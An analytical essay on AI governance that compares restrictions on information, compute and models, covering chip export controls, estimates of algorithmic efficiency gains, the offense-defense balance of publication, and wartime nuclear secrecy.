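# Restricting information, compute or models: how effective is each as a way to regulate AI?

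## What the three approaches restrict and how to compare them

Most regulation of technology applies to the people who sell or use it. Governments that worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have also begun to act earlier, by limiting who can build or run the most capable systems. They can restrict information, compute or models. An information restriction is a rule or practice that limits who may publish, share or learn knowledge, such as research results, training methods, source code or hazardous scientific data. A compute restriction limits who may buy, own or use AI chips, or how much computation a developer may use to train one system. A model restriction limits the release or export of a trained AI system, or access to it. These restrictions are meant to reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and a rival's military lead, and some researchers add human extinction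 to the list.

### From inputs to weights

Researchers call data, algorithms and computing power (compute) the "AI triad" of technical inputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes data as the raw material, compute as the engine that processes it and algorithms as the instructions for processing it. The paper adds the skilled people who put the three together.

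Training turns these inputs into a model. The chips run an algorithm over enormous amounts of text, images or other data, repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, which are often billions of internal numbers, to improve its outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable chips and can alter it by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. Developers measure the computation used in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, such as 10^26 FLOP, above which a rule applies.

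American controls on chip exports to China are the best-known compute restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set the current terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The office reviews applications case by case for chips with a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which include Nvidia's H200. It presumes that it will refuse applications for chips that reach either limit. The exporter must certify that shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who would use them remotely, since companies can rent computing power over the internet without owning chips.

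Some researchers want to cap computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out a regime in which states would ban all training runs above a compute threshold and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres.

Model restrictions apply once a model's weights exist. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national's access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model. The order covered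 foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. American law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export".

### Three kinds of information restriction

People often use "restricting information" in AI to mean different things. Some mean limiting algorithmic know-how, which is knowledge, published or secret, of how to build and train AI systems efficiently. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) includes such a limit. Its Article VIII covers research on AI algorithms and on better AI chips. An international body would classify each line of research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and open it to review, and they would have to prevent prohibited research.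 The treaty would also restrict chips themselves, and the limits on research and chips depend on each other. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that if governments controlled only compute, progress would continue through better algorithms and data.

Limits on hazardous subject knowledge, such as knowledge about viruses, could leave general AI research to carry on as before, because that knowledge has nothing to do with how AI works. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The premise is that a model that was never trained on the most dangerous data will be worse at tasks such as designing a virus that spreads more easily. More than 100 researchers had earlier endorsed data controls in principle at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic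 engineering. Some developers already leave viral data out of their training sets voluntarily, but they have no expert-backed guidance on which data matters and have to guess, as the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu complained in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

Companies also restrict information when they keep their training methods secret to protect their products, but they can stop whenever openness becomes more profitable. Outsiders may struggle to tell this commercial secrecy from caution. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and researchers, warned in its project on publication norms that a firm might protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility".

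Evidence about one of these kinds rarely applies to another. For example, if trade secrets leaked out of AI companies within a year, that would be highly relevant to whether a state could hold back algorithmic know-how, but almost irrelevant to whether users of a virus sequence database should have to identify themselves.

### Information and tools

Weights are hard to classify. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models (those whose weights anyone may download) total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and people can copy them like any other file. But people almost always download weights to run them on chips rather than to read them.

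In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) bases an account of AI release on the fact that software is both information and a tool. People can read, copy and share it, and they can also run it on a suitable computer to do things. A developer can therefore share a model either by handing over the file or by keeping the file on its own servers and letting people use the model remotely, through a website or a programming interface. Shevlane calls the second option structured access and compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

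His case for it begins with the difficulty of withholding only the dangerous part of the information. Withholding part of the information can work well for plain facts. For example, a sniffer dog signals that a bag contains explosives and reveals nothing else about the contents. But a model, like a weapon's blueprint, has no separate harmful part to remove. The whole has many good and bad uses, and Shevlane finds "no sweet spot" at which users know enough for only the good ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to get text out of it. Users couldn't use the model at all unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Information is also hard to take back, and its recipients can share it with people the developer never vetted. The operator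 of a hosted model, by contrast, can refuse requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and change its mind later.

However, hosting protects only the model, not the ideas behind it. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and follows the release of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. OpenAI controlled use of the model in detail through its interface. But it also published papers on GPT-3 and on "scaling laws", which measure how performance grows with data, compute and model size, and it could not control how others used those ideas. Several Chinese groups later built similar models. One critic, Connor Leahy, attributed 99.9% of the damage from GPT-3 to the publication of the GPT-3 paper. The figure is rhetorical, but if know-how is the main hazard, restricting models does not address it.

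In a comparison of the three approaches, limits on weights belong with model restrictions, whether the weights are shared as a file or kept on a server, because anyone with the weights and the chips to run them has a working model. Limits on training code belong with information restrictions, because the code describes a method, and someone who reads it still needs data, chips and skill to produce a capable model.

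In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, in a rule that the government later withdrew. The controls did not cover weights that were freely available to the public, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. In effect, the rule treated published weights as public knowledge rather than controlled technology.

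### Three aims

Governments and researchers pursue at least three aims with these measures and do not always distinguish between them. The first is to slow the whole field, including their own side. This is the aim of Barnett's proposal and the draft treaty, both from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The second is to keep a rival state behind, an explicit aim of the 2026 chip rule, which cites the need to maintain American technological superiority. The third is to keep dangerous abilities away from small groups such as terrorists or criminal gangs.

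Chip controls can serve one aim and fail another. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work), Barnett notes, but running the finished model takes a cluster of only a few. A state that cannot import chips in bulk will therefore struggle to train at the frontier, but export controls hardly affect a small group that downloads an open-weight model, because it needs so little hardware. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises policy debates for moving from the claim that compute is a bottleneck for frontier research to the claim that it is a proxy for the risk of weapons. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, concede that specialised models with dangerous abilities may need little of it.

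Export controls also do not slow the field as a whole. The 2026 rule protects the pace of American development by requiring exporters to show that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order. Controls on pathogen data might hinder an amateur, but they would do little against a state with its own virology laboratories and would not slow AI research in general.

### What to measure

The obvious way to judge a restriction is by how long it delays violators, which depends on who they are. Scher distinguishes three types of violator: a state with a covert programme, good security and perhaps secret data centres; an established AI company that is highly competent and mostly obeys the law; and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. The same rule might delay the academics for years, the company for as long as it fears prosecution, and the state hardly at all.

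Detectability is the chance that somebody notices a breach. A large data centre uses a lot of power and is hard to hide, whereas research can be almost invisible. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic innovations in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett found that developers had worked out around half of these innovations with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

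A rule can leak even if no one breaks it, meaning that the wrong people get what it restricts by another route. For example, a developer may keep data about viruses out of its model, but as long as that data remains on the web, others can fine-tune the published model on it and restore the missing ability, as Axios points out.

A government can lift a restriction on hosted models if it proves to be a mistake. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department dropped its controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. How easily a government can undo a failure to restrict something varies. Barnett rates the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and both continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. These ratings are his own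 judgements, though the one about releasing model weights seems hard to dispute.

The speed at which a measure weakens matters most for compute thresholds. A model's ability depends on effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer FLOP, so a fixed threshold catches fewer of the models with that ability. If the computation needed today is C and algorithmic progress divides it by g every year, a developer needs only C/gᵗ after t years. Barnett collects estimates of g that run from 3 to 60. A model that takes 10,000 GPUs to train today would need only eight after about six and a half years at the lowest rate, or about 21 months at the highest. This arithmetic assumes steady progress and a training run of unchanged length, and neither is certain, but the wide range shows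 how little researchers know about how long a threshold will remain effective.

Some rules are designed to weaken over time. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the withdrawn control on weights exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. Each stronger open release would therefore have narrowed the control.

A rule is legally durable if it survives both the courts and the next government. The control on weights was not durable, since the Biden administration issued it in its last days and the next administration dropped it.

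Side effects are burdens on people whom a restriction does not target. The June 2026 order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic complied by switching off the two models for all its customers. Losses to society are broader and include research that nobody does and products that nobody builds. Partnership on AI stresses that open publication lets others catch errors and work on defences, so secrecy can reduce safety as well as knowledge. Sastry and colleagues worry that restricting compute could harm privacy and concentrate power.

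### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline for comparing these approaches is no restriction at all. A restriction's value then depends on marginal risk, meaning how much danger a model or publication adds to what existing sources already make possible. Anthropic made an argument of this kind against the order of June 2026. It said that the jailbreak had exposed only minor software flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws too. If that is right, the order did little to reduce risk. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government had given it no written details of the concern.

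The other baseline is to target harmful uses rather than knowledge, chips or models. Shevlane observes that this is the usual approach to new technologies. Courts can punish fraud or a cyberattack whatever software the culprit used, and companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences. Such measures don't burden most researchers and users. They work poorly when the culprit is out of reach or when the first misuse would kill so many people that punishment comes too late. Sastry and colleagues would therefore reserve compute controls for risks that justify action in advance.

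## Theoretical arguments for and against controlling information

### The four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips are easier to control than ideas. First, compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that can cover several football fields. For example, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips announced by Amazon's cloud business would draw more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling. Second, compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. Third, it is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they are. Fourth, only a few companies supply it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces.

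Algorithmic know-how does much worse on the first two properties. A new training method can begin as a few lines of code on one researcher's computer, where satellites can't detect it. A company can keep the method secret for a while, but once it is published, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Any number of people can also use the same method at once, whereas a chip busy with one job can't do another. Sastry and colleagues therefore rate algorithms low on detectability and excludability.

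They rate algorithms medium on quantifiability and concentration of supply. Researchers can measure how much computation a new method saves, but nobody can count the people who have understood it. Barnett points out that fairly few researchers can push the frontier forward, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Watching these people, rather than papers, is probably the most promising way to restrict know-how. Trained models are rated low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability and high on concentration of supply.

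These ratings are the authors' judgements rather than measurements. Several of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and a summary of the same report, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, calls it healthy to suspect them of bias. Compute is also less visible than a "high" rating implies. A state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who finds one still doesn't know what its chips are computing.

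Governments restrict ideas through intellectual property, contracts and criminal law, but these tools work badly across borders. Sastry and colleagues worry that such rules would mostly hold back domestic and law-abiding researchers. They cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

A shortage of chips can hold people back even when the know-how is public. After OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, the first groups to reproduce the model were those with a lot of compute, or with large grants from such groups. But a shortage only has this effect while capable models need a lot of compute.

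### How algorithmic progress erodes compute limits

The main argument for restricting information is that compute limits become less effective as algorithms improve. If g is again the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26/gᵗ FLOP after t years. The starting figure is realistic, since the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

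If the requirement fell a thousandfold, to 10^23 FLOP, eight H100s could meet it in about a year, and roughly 100 could meet it in a month. This assumes that developers get 40% of each chip's peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Inspectors could not reliably find clusters that small, so a compute threshold would be very hard to enforce.

This takes log(1,000)/log(g) years. The table gives the number of years for four values of g from the published range, and the number it would take if limits on research halved g.

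| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Years until 10^26 FLOP falls to 10^23 | Years if g is halved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, halving g delays a thousandfold fall by more than ten years when g is 3, but by only about four months when g is 60. A thousandfold fall takes about ten halvings of the requirement, and halving g removes one of these per year. That cuts the rate by nearly two-thirds when g is 3 (from 1.6 halvings a year to 0.6), but by only about a sixth when g is 60 (from 5.9 to 4.9). A research restriction that sounds strict could therefore achieve very little if progress is fast.

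Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the hardware performance a given sum buys grows about 1.3 times per year. Combined with g = 3, this divides the cost of a given capability by 3.9 each year, or by about a thousand in five years.

A government could keep lowering its compute threshold, but Barnett points out that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor or, in the extreme case, on a single consumer graphics card. He concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to hold back AI progress for more than a few months.

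Defenders of compute restrictions can reasonably reply that how well the restrictions work depends on their aim. Heim and colleagues accept that greater efficiency makes compute harder to detect and harder to deny to others, but they distinguish absolute capabilities from relative ones. As long as larger training runs produce better models, the best models will come from the few developers with the most chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A group that can never use more than 10^23 FLOP still benefits from better algorithms, but if the leading developers benefit equally and also increase their compute fivefold a year, the ratio of their compute to the group's grows by a factor of 125 in three years.

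A chip restriction could keep a rival state behind for a long time, even as the rival comes to match today's best models. That lead helps little if the concern is a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Some specialised systems already need little compute to train. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than people can and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train.

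### Why estimates of progress run from 3 to 60

A lot depends on g, and researchers don't all measure the same thing. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) distinguishes two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches that capability. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic improvements raise the capability of the best models at a given amount of compute. Frontier progress is hard to measure because it requires estimating how well the algorithms of 2012 would have performed with vastly more compute than anyone gave them. Catch-up progress matters more for a compute threshold, since the threshold fails when people can reach a known dangerous capability below it.

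The estimate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and left out the later stages that teach it to follow instructions or reason. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, acknowledges that his method wrongly assumed all developers had equally good algorithms at any one time, and that a critic has argued the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

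Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put scores from many tests on a single scale. Their main method estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 6 a year. As a check, they also looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. This gave yearly reductions by factors of between 2 and 400, with a median of about 10, but they consider the method quite unreliable. It can give implausible rates when models are released close together. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Naively extending that to a full year gives a reduction by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

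Scher mainly used the direct method, on models from 2023 to 2025, and included the effects of later training stages. For each level of capability, he took the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the minimum compute was falling. The median rate across levels was 16 and a weighted average was 57, which he rounds to 60, but the rates for individual levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000. His own best guess is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

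One commenter objected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a median of 16 again and an average of 44, and the commenter withdrew the point. Two other objections stand. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the tests, and "reasoning" models use more computation each time they answer, which training compute doesn't include. Scher and the commenter still made similar forecasts for the following year: Scher expected the compute needed for one high score to fall 20-fold, and the commenter expected about 13-fold.

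Part of catch-up progress comes from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Estimates of training compute usually leave out the teacher. A high value of g may therefore hold only for people who can use a stronger model, and a government could lower it by restricting access to models rather than knowledge. Such restrictions would come too late for open-weight models, since anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it as a teacher.

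Ho thinks that most of the gains may come from better data rather than new algorithms, although he isn't sure that the numbers support this. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts progress at only about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. If that is right, limits on publishing new algorithms would leave much of the progress unaffected, because companies could keep filtering, buying and generating better training data.

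The main complication for the erosion argument is that efficiency gains may depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed. These innovations gave less than a tenfold gain in total, and the researchers estimate that others would contribute less than another factor of ten. By contrast, Ho's 2024 figures imply a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

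Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, from an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. In their experiments it needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16, as Epoch AI reads their graph. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they can account for a gain of 3,360 times, and two innovations whose benefits depend on scale make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. (The conference listing of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930 times, which suggests how sensitive such totals are.)

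If some algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and governments would have less need to restrict research. But the evidence is not yet strong enough to support that conclusion. The transformer runs stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10^17, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude or more.

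Their small runs are also far smaller than the training runs that worry regulators. Eight H100s running for a year reach 10^23 FLOP, the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues expect large gains. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which points to better data rather than scale. Ho's overall guess for g is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Across that interval, the thousandfold fall would take between just under two years and ten years.

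### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The erosion argument concerns general knowledge of how to train models, but governments and researchers also have to decide whether a particular paper, dataset or piece of code should be public. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, model this decision by comparing how much a publication helps people who want to do harm with how much it helps those who want to stop them.

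Publishing research does little to help attackers who would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Publication also does little to help attackers who can't absorb and use what they read, for example because the work needs expensive equipment or skills that the paper doesn't teach. It therefore matters most for attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

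Each part of an AI release helps different people. A scientific insight helps strong teams that had narrowly missed it, code helps weaker teams, and weights help people who can't afford the training run. Restricting the weights while publishing the paper could therefore stop an amateur but not a well-funded laboratory.

For defenders, the most important factors are whether a fix exists and how easily it can be distributed. Software flaws are relatively easy to fix because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Flaws in physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems.

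Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse is often more like the locks, because the weaknesses it exploits are hard to fix. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Automatic detection is of limited help. In tests of the detector for Grover, a model that writes fake news, articles that had passed the detector once were harder to detect afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

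Researchers often defend publishing by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should set this argument aside and ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. That makes sense for a professional norm, but a national government can't set policy for the whole field. A domestic ban will achieve little if foreign researchers are about to publish the same thing.

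The model also leaves out the benefits of publication for science and the economy, as the paper acknowledges. It fits weapon-like discoveries better than algorithmic know-how, because a paper on cheaper training describes no attack that anyone could patch and helps almost everyone who builds models. Perhaps the model's most useful lesson is that compute restrictions shrink the Goldilocks zone, because readers without chips can't do much with such a paper.

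In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls these risks information hazards, which he defines as risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, from idea hazards, where the general idea is dangerous even without the details. A government can put a sequence behind a login, but an idea is harder to control because someone who knows it can pass it on in one sentence.

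Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which arise when someone draws attention to a dangerous fact that is already available. Attempts at secrecy can draw such attention, since an adversary may infer that hidden information is valuable. This is a problem for any regime that sorts research into permitted and prohibited lines, because a rival would learn from the list which lines look promising.

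In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expects more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the longer term, openness about source code and science could bring competitors closer together around the time that somebody builds very advanced AI. The leader might then be unable to take any safety measure that causes delay without losing its lead. He is more favourable to openness about safety techniques and developers' goals, which suggests that a sensible restriction on information would be selective. Secrecy also makes oversight harder. Shevlane and Dafoe, citing Bostrom, note that open research lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing and hold them accountable.

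### Moving control towards algorithms and data

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argues that regulators should prepare for large computing clusters to matter less. Kembery expects small, hidden, modified and open-weight models to spread beyond the reach of compute thresholds. He cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. He calculates that, on that trend, training a model like Microsoft's small Phi-3 would cost about $83 in 2029.

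Kembery would therefore extend control to algorithms, decentralised computing services and what he calls capability keys. A capability key is information that unlocks new abilities in an existing model without much extra compute, such as a powerful fine-tuning dataset. Part of his proposal restricts models, because he counts weights among the algorithms and wants developers to offer structured access to them. To restrict information, he would have companies write policies on which findings they share, and have websites take down dangerous material.

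Sastry and colleagues rate these inputs as the hardest to control, an objection Kembery mostly concedes. A policy on releasing models covers one kind of decision, whereas a policy on information has to cover papers, conversations and posts on many websites. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already had rules against some harmful content, but Kembery took about two minutes to find a post there describing how to bypass Glaze, a tool that protects artists' work from AI imitation.

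Kembery defends imperfect control by comparing the spread of information to that of a disease. If each person tells one other person instead of five, the sixth round reaches one new person instead of 15,625. This seems right for rumours inside a company or a closed forum, but it is much less convincing for a paper on a public website, which everyone can read at once. Kembery also says that a delay of hours or days could give developers time to respond. That could help with a jailbreak on a hosted model, which its operator can fix, but a cheaper way to train models gives developers nothing to fix.

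Barnett's case is strongest when he suggests that the safest course is sometimes not to fund dangerous research at all, because nobody can copy a result that doesn't exist. But the government would then have to stop the research itself, at home and abroad, and he lists several ways this could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse monitoring, and states could hide classified programmes or refuse inspections. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, rules aimed at human researchers would be much less effective.

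### Slowing research or delaying leaks

In the erosion calculation, a limit that slows research reduces g, so its benefit grows every year. Secrecy alone does not change g for the insiders. If their secrets leak after a fixed time, outsiders make the same progress, delayed by that time. With a one-year delay and g = 3, it could take outsiders 7.3 years instead of 6.3 to reach, with 10^23 FLOP, the capability that originally required 10^26 FLOP.

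A lag gives insiders a larger advantage when progress is fast. With a one-year lag, outsiders need three times as much compute as insiders if g is 3, and 60 times as much if g is 60. When g is 60, a one-year lag delays the thousandfold fall by a year, while halving g delays it by only about four months. The case for secrecy under fast progress is therefore stronger than it appears from the table alone, provided that secrets really last a year.

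Theory doesn't establish whether restricting information would extend the life of a compute threshold by much. The four properties rank inputs by how easy they are to control, but not by how many months a control will last. Shevlane and Dafoe's model identifies who gains from a publication, but doesn't estimate how much sooner they gain the knowledge. The erosion formula doesn't show how far a ban would reduce g, since a ban might stop the most important work or only drive it into companies and secret programmes. Information restrictions would barely extend the threshold's life if secrets leak within weeks and banned research continues elsewhere, but they could matter more than the threshold itself if secrets last for years or a ban removes most of the progress.

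## Historical cases: nuclear, cryptographic and biological knowledge

Scientists and governments have tried several times to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading, and their attempts give some idea of how long secrets last and what a ban on research can stop. The attempt to restrict nuclear physics came closest to success, but it is also the hardest to interpret because governments controlled uranium and equipment as well as information.

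### Physicists censor themselves

In January 1939, news reached New York that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried since 1933 about a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split others. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs from letters and telegrams how Szilard tried to persuade every laboratory outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard raised the idea with him.

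Szilard still nearly succeeded. By early April the Columbia group had asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers, a group in Washington had promised to cooperate, and two leading British physicists supported the plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. The plan failed because Frédéric Joliot and two colleagues in Paris rejected it. They believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact and feared losing money for nuclear power research if somebody else published first. They had also learned of an American press release that seemed to give the main result away, although it described a different, harmless one. On April 22 *Nature* published their estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. According to Weart, this paper set off official research programmes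 in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

Self-censorship worked a year later. Szilard withheld his own long paper on reactors in February 1940, and in May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper in which Turner predicted that reactors could produce a new bomb material, later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process because they had not seen its connection with fission. Protests from other physicists helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee that screened fission papers for the journals. He promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

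The war probably did more than Szilard's arguments to bring this about. German troops were overrunning France, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

The absence of publications itself revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. This is a good example of Bostrom's attention hazard, though it's hard to say how much the letter mattered, since Soviet spies had already sent Moscow a British report on the bomb.

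### The graphite secret

The most famous result that physicists withheld in 1940 was a measurement of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, which made graphite promising, and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi to keep the measurement secret. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption. The German programme gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025), a legal analysis of possible limits on AI research, quotes a similar account.

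Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this story. They translated the German reports and recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Physicists express neutron absorption in millibarns (mb), and a good moderator has a low figure. Bothe measured 9.2 mb for the purest graphite that German industry made in bulk. After subtracting the impurities he could detect, he got 7.5 mb for carbon itself, just below the 7.8 mb limit that a colleague had calculated for a chain reaction. The true figure is about 3.2 mb. Bothe had missed traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly.

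But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within a few months, and the German army knew about his finding when it reviewed the programme in February 1942. The army still rejected graphite because it saw no practical way to make it purer. Imports of petroleum coke from America, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and German steelmakers were desperately short of coke of any kind.

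The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. In early 1941 Fermi's group was just as puzzled by its boron measurements, and Szilard thought heavy water or beryllium looked more promising. Then physicists visiting a graphite company found that it was using unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil refiner. The project also had the highest wartime priority, which let it take over the production of the largest graphite manufacturer. With modern corrections, the resulting graphite had a neutron absorption cross-section of 4.1 millibarns, compared with 7.7 millibarns for the German graphite.

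An even better reason to doubt the value of the secret is that Werner Heisenberg, the leading German theorist, had already predicted a figure of 3.0 mb for carbon in December 1939. Anderson and Fermi got the same figure, almost certainly through a measurement error. Publication would therefore have confirmed a number the Germans already had. It might have encouraged them to look for purer graphite sooner, and a Siemens manager claimed after the war that his company could have supplied a small quantity in 1940. However, the Americans wanted 250 tons for their first reactor. Access to suitable coke, the raw material for graphite, probably mattered more than secrecy. The secret may also have held back America's British allies, whose scientists still considered carbon an unlikely choice.

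### Secrets and uranium in the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, stresses how much Soviet physicists worked out for themselves (*David Holloway's Interview*, Nuclear Museum, 2018). By 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. They built on a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee in Britain, who had wondered whether he should publish it. Peierls also used it as the basis for the secret memorandum that started British work on the bomb.

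Espionage also helped the Soviet programme a lot. According to another account from the Nuclear Museum, Soviet intelligence failed for years to contact the people it had picked out in America, and learned about the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, mainly through Britain. Later the physicist Klaus Fuchs sent information from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, including a description of the plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb copied. He also reported that plutonium sometimes splits spontaneously, which complicates the design of a bomb. Soviet scientists could not have measured this themselves because they had no plutonium. Holloway thinks stolen secrets saved the Soviet programme months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995).

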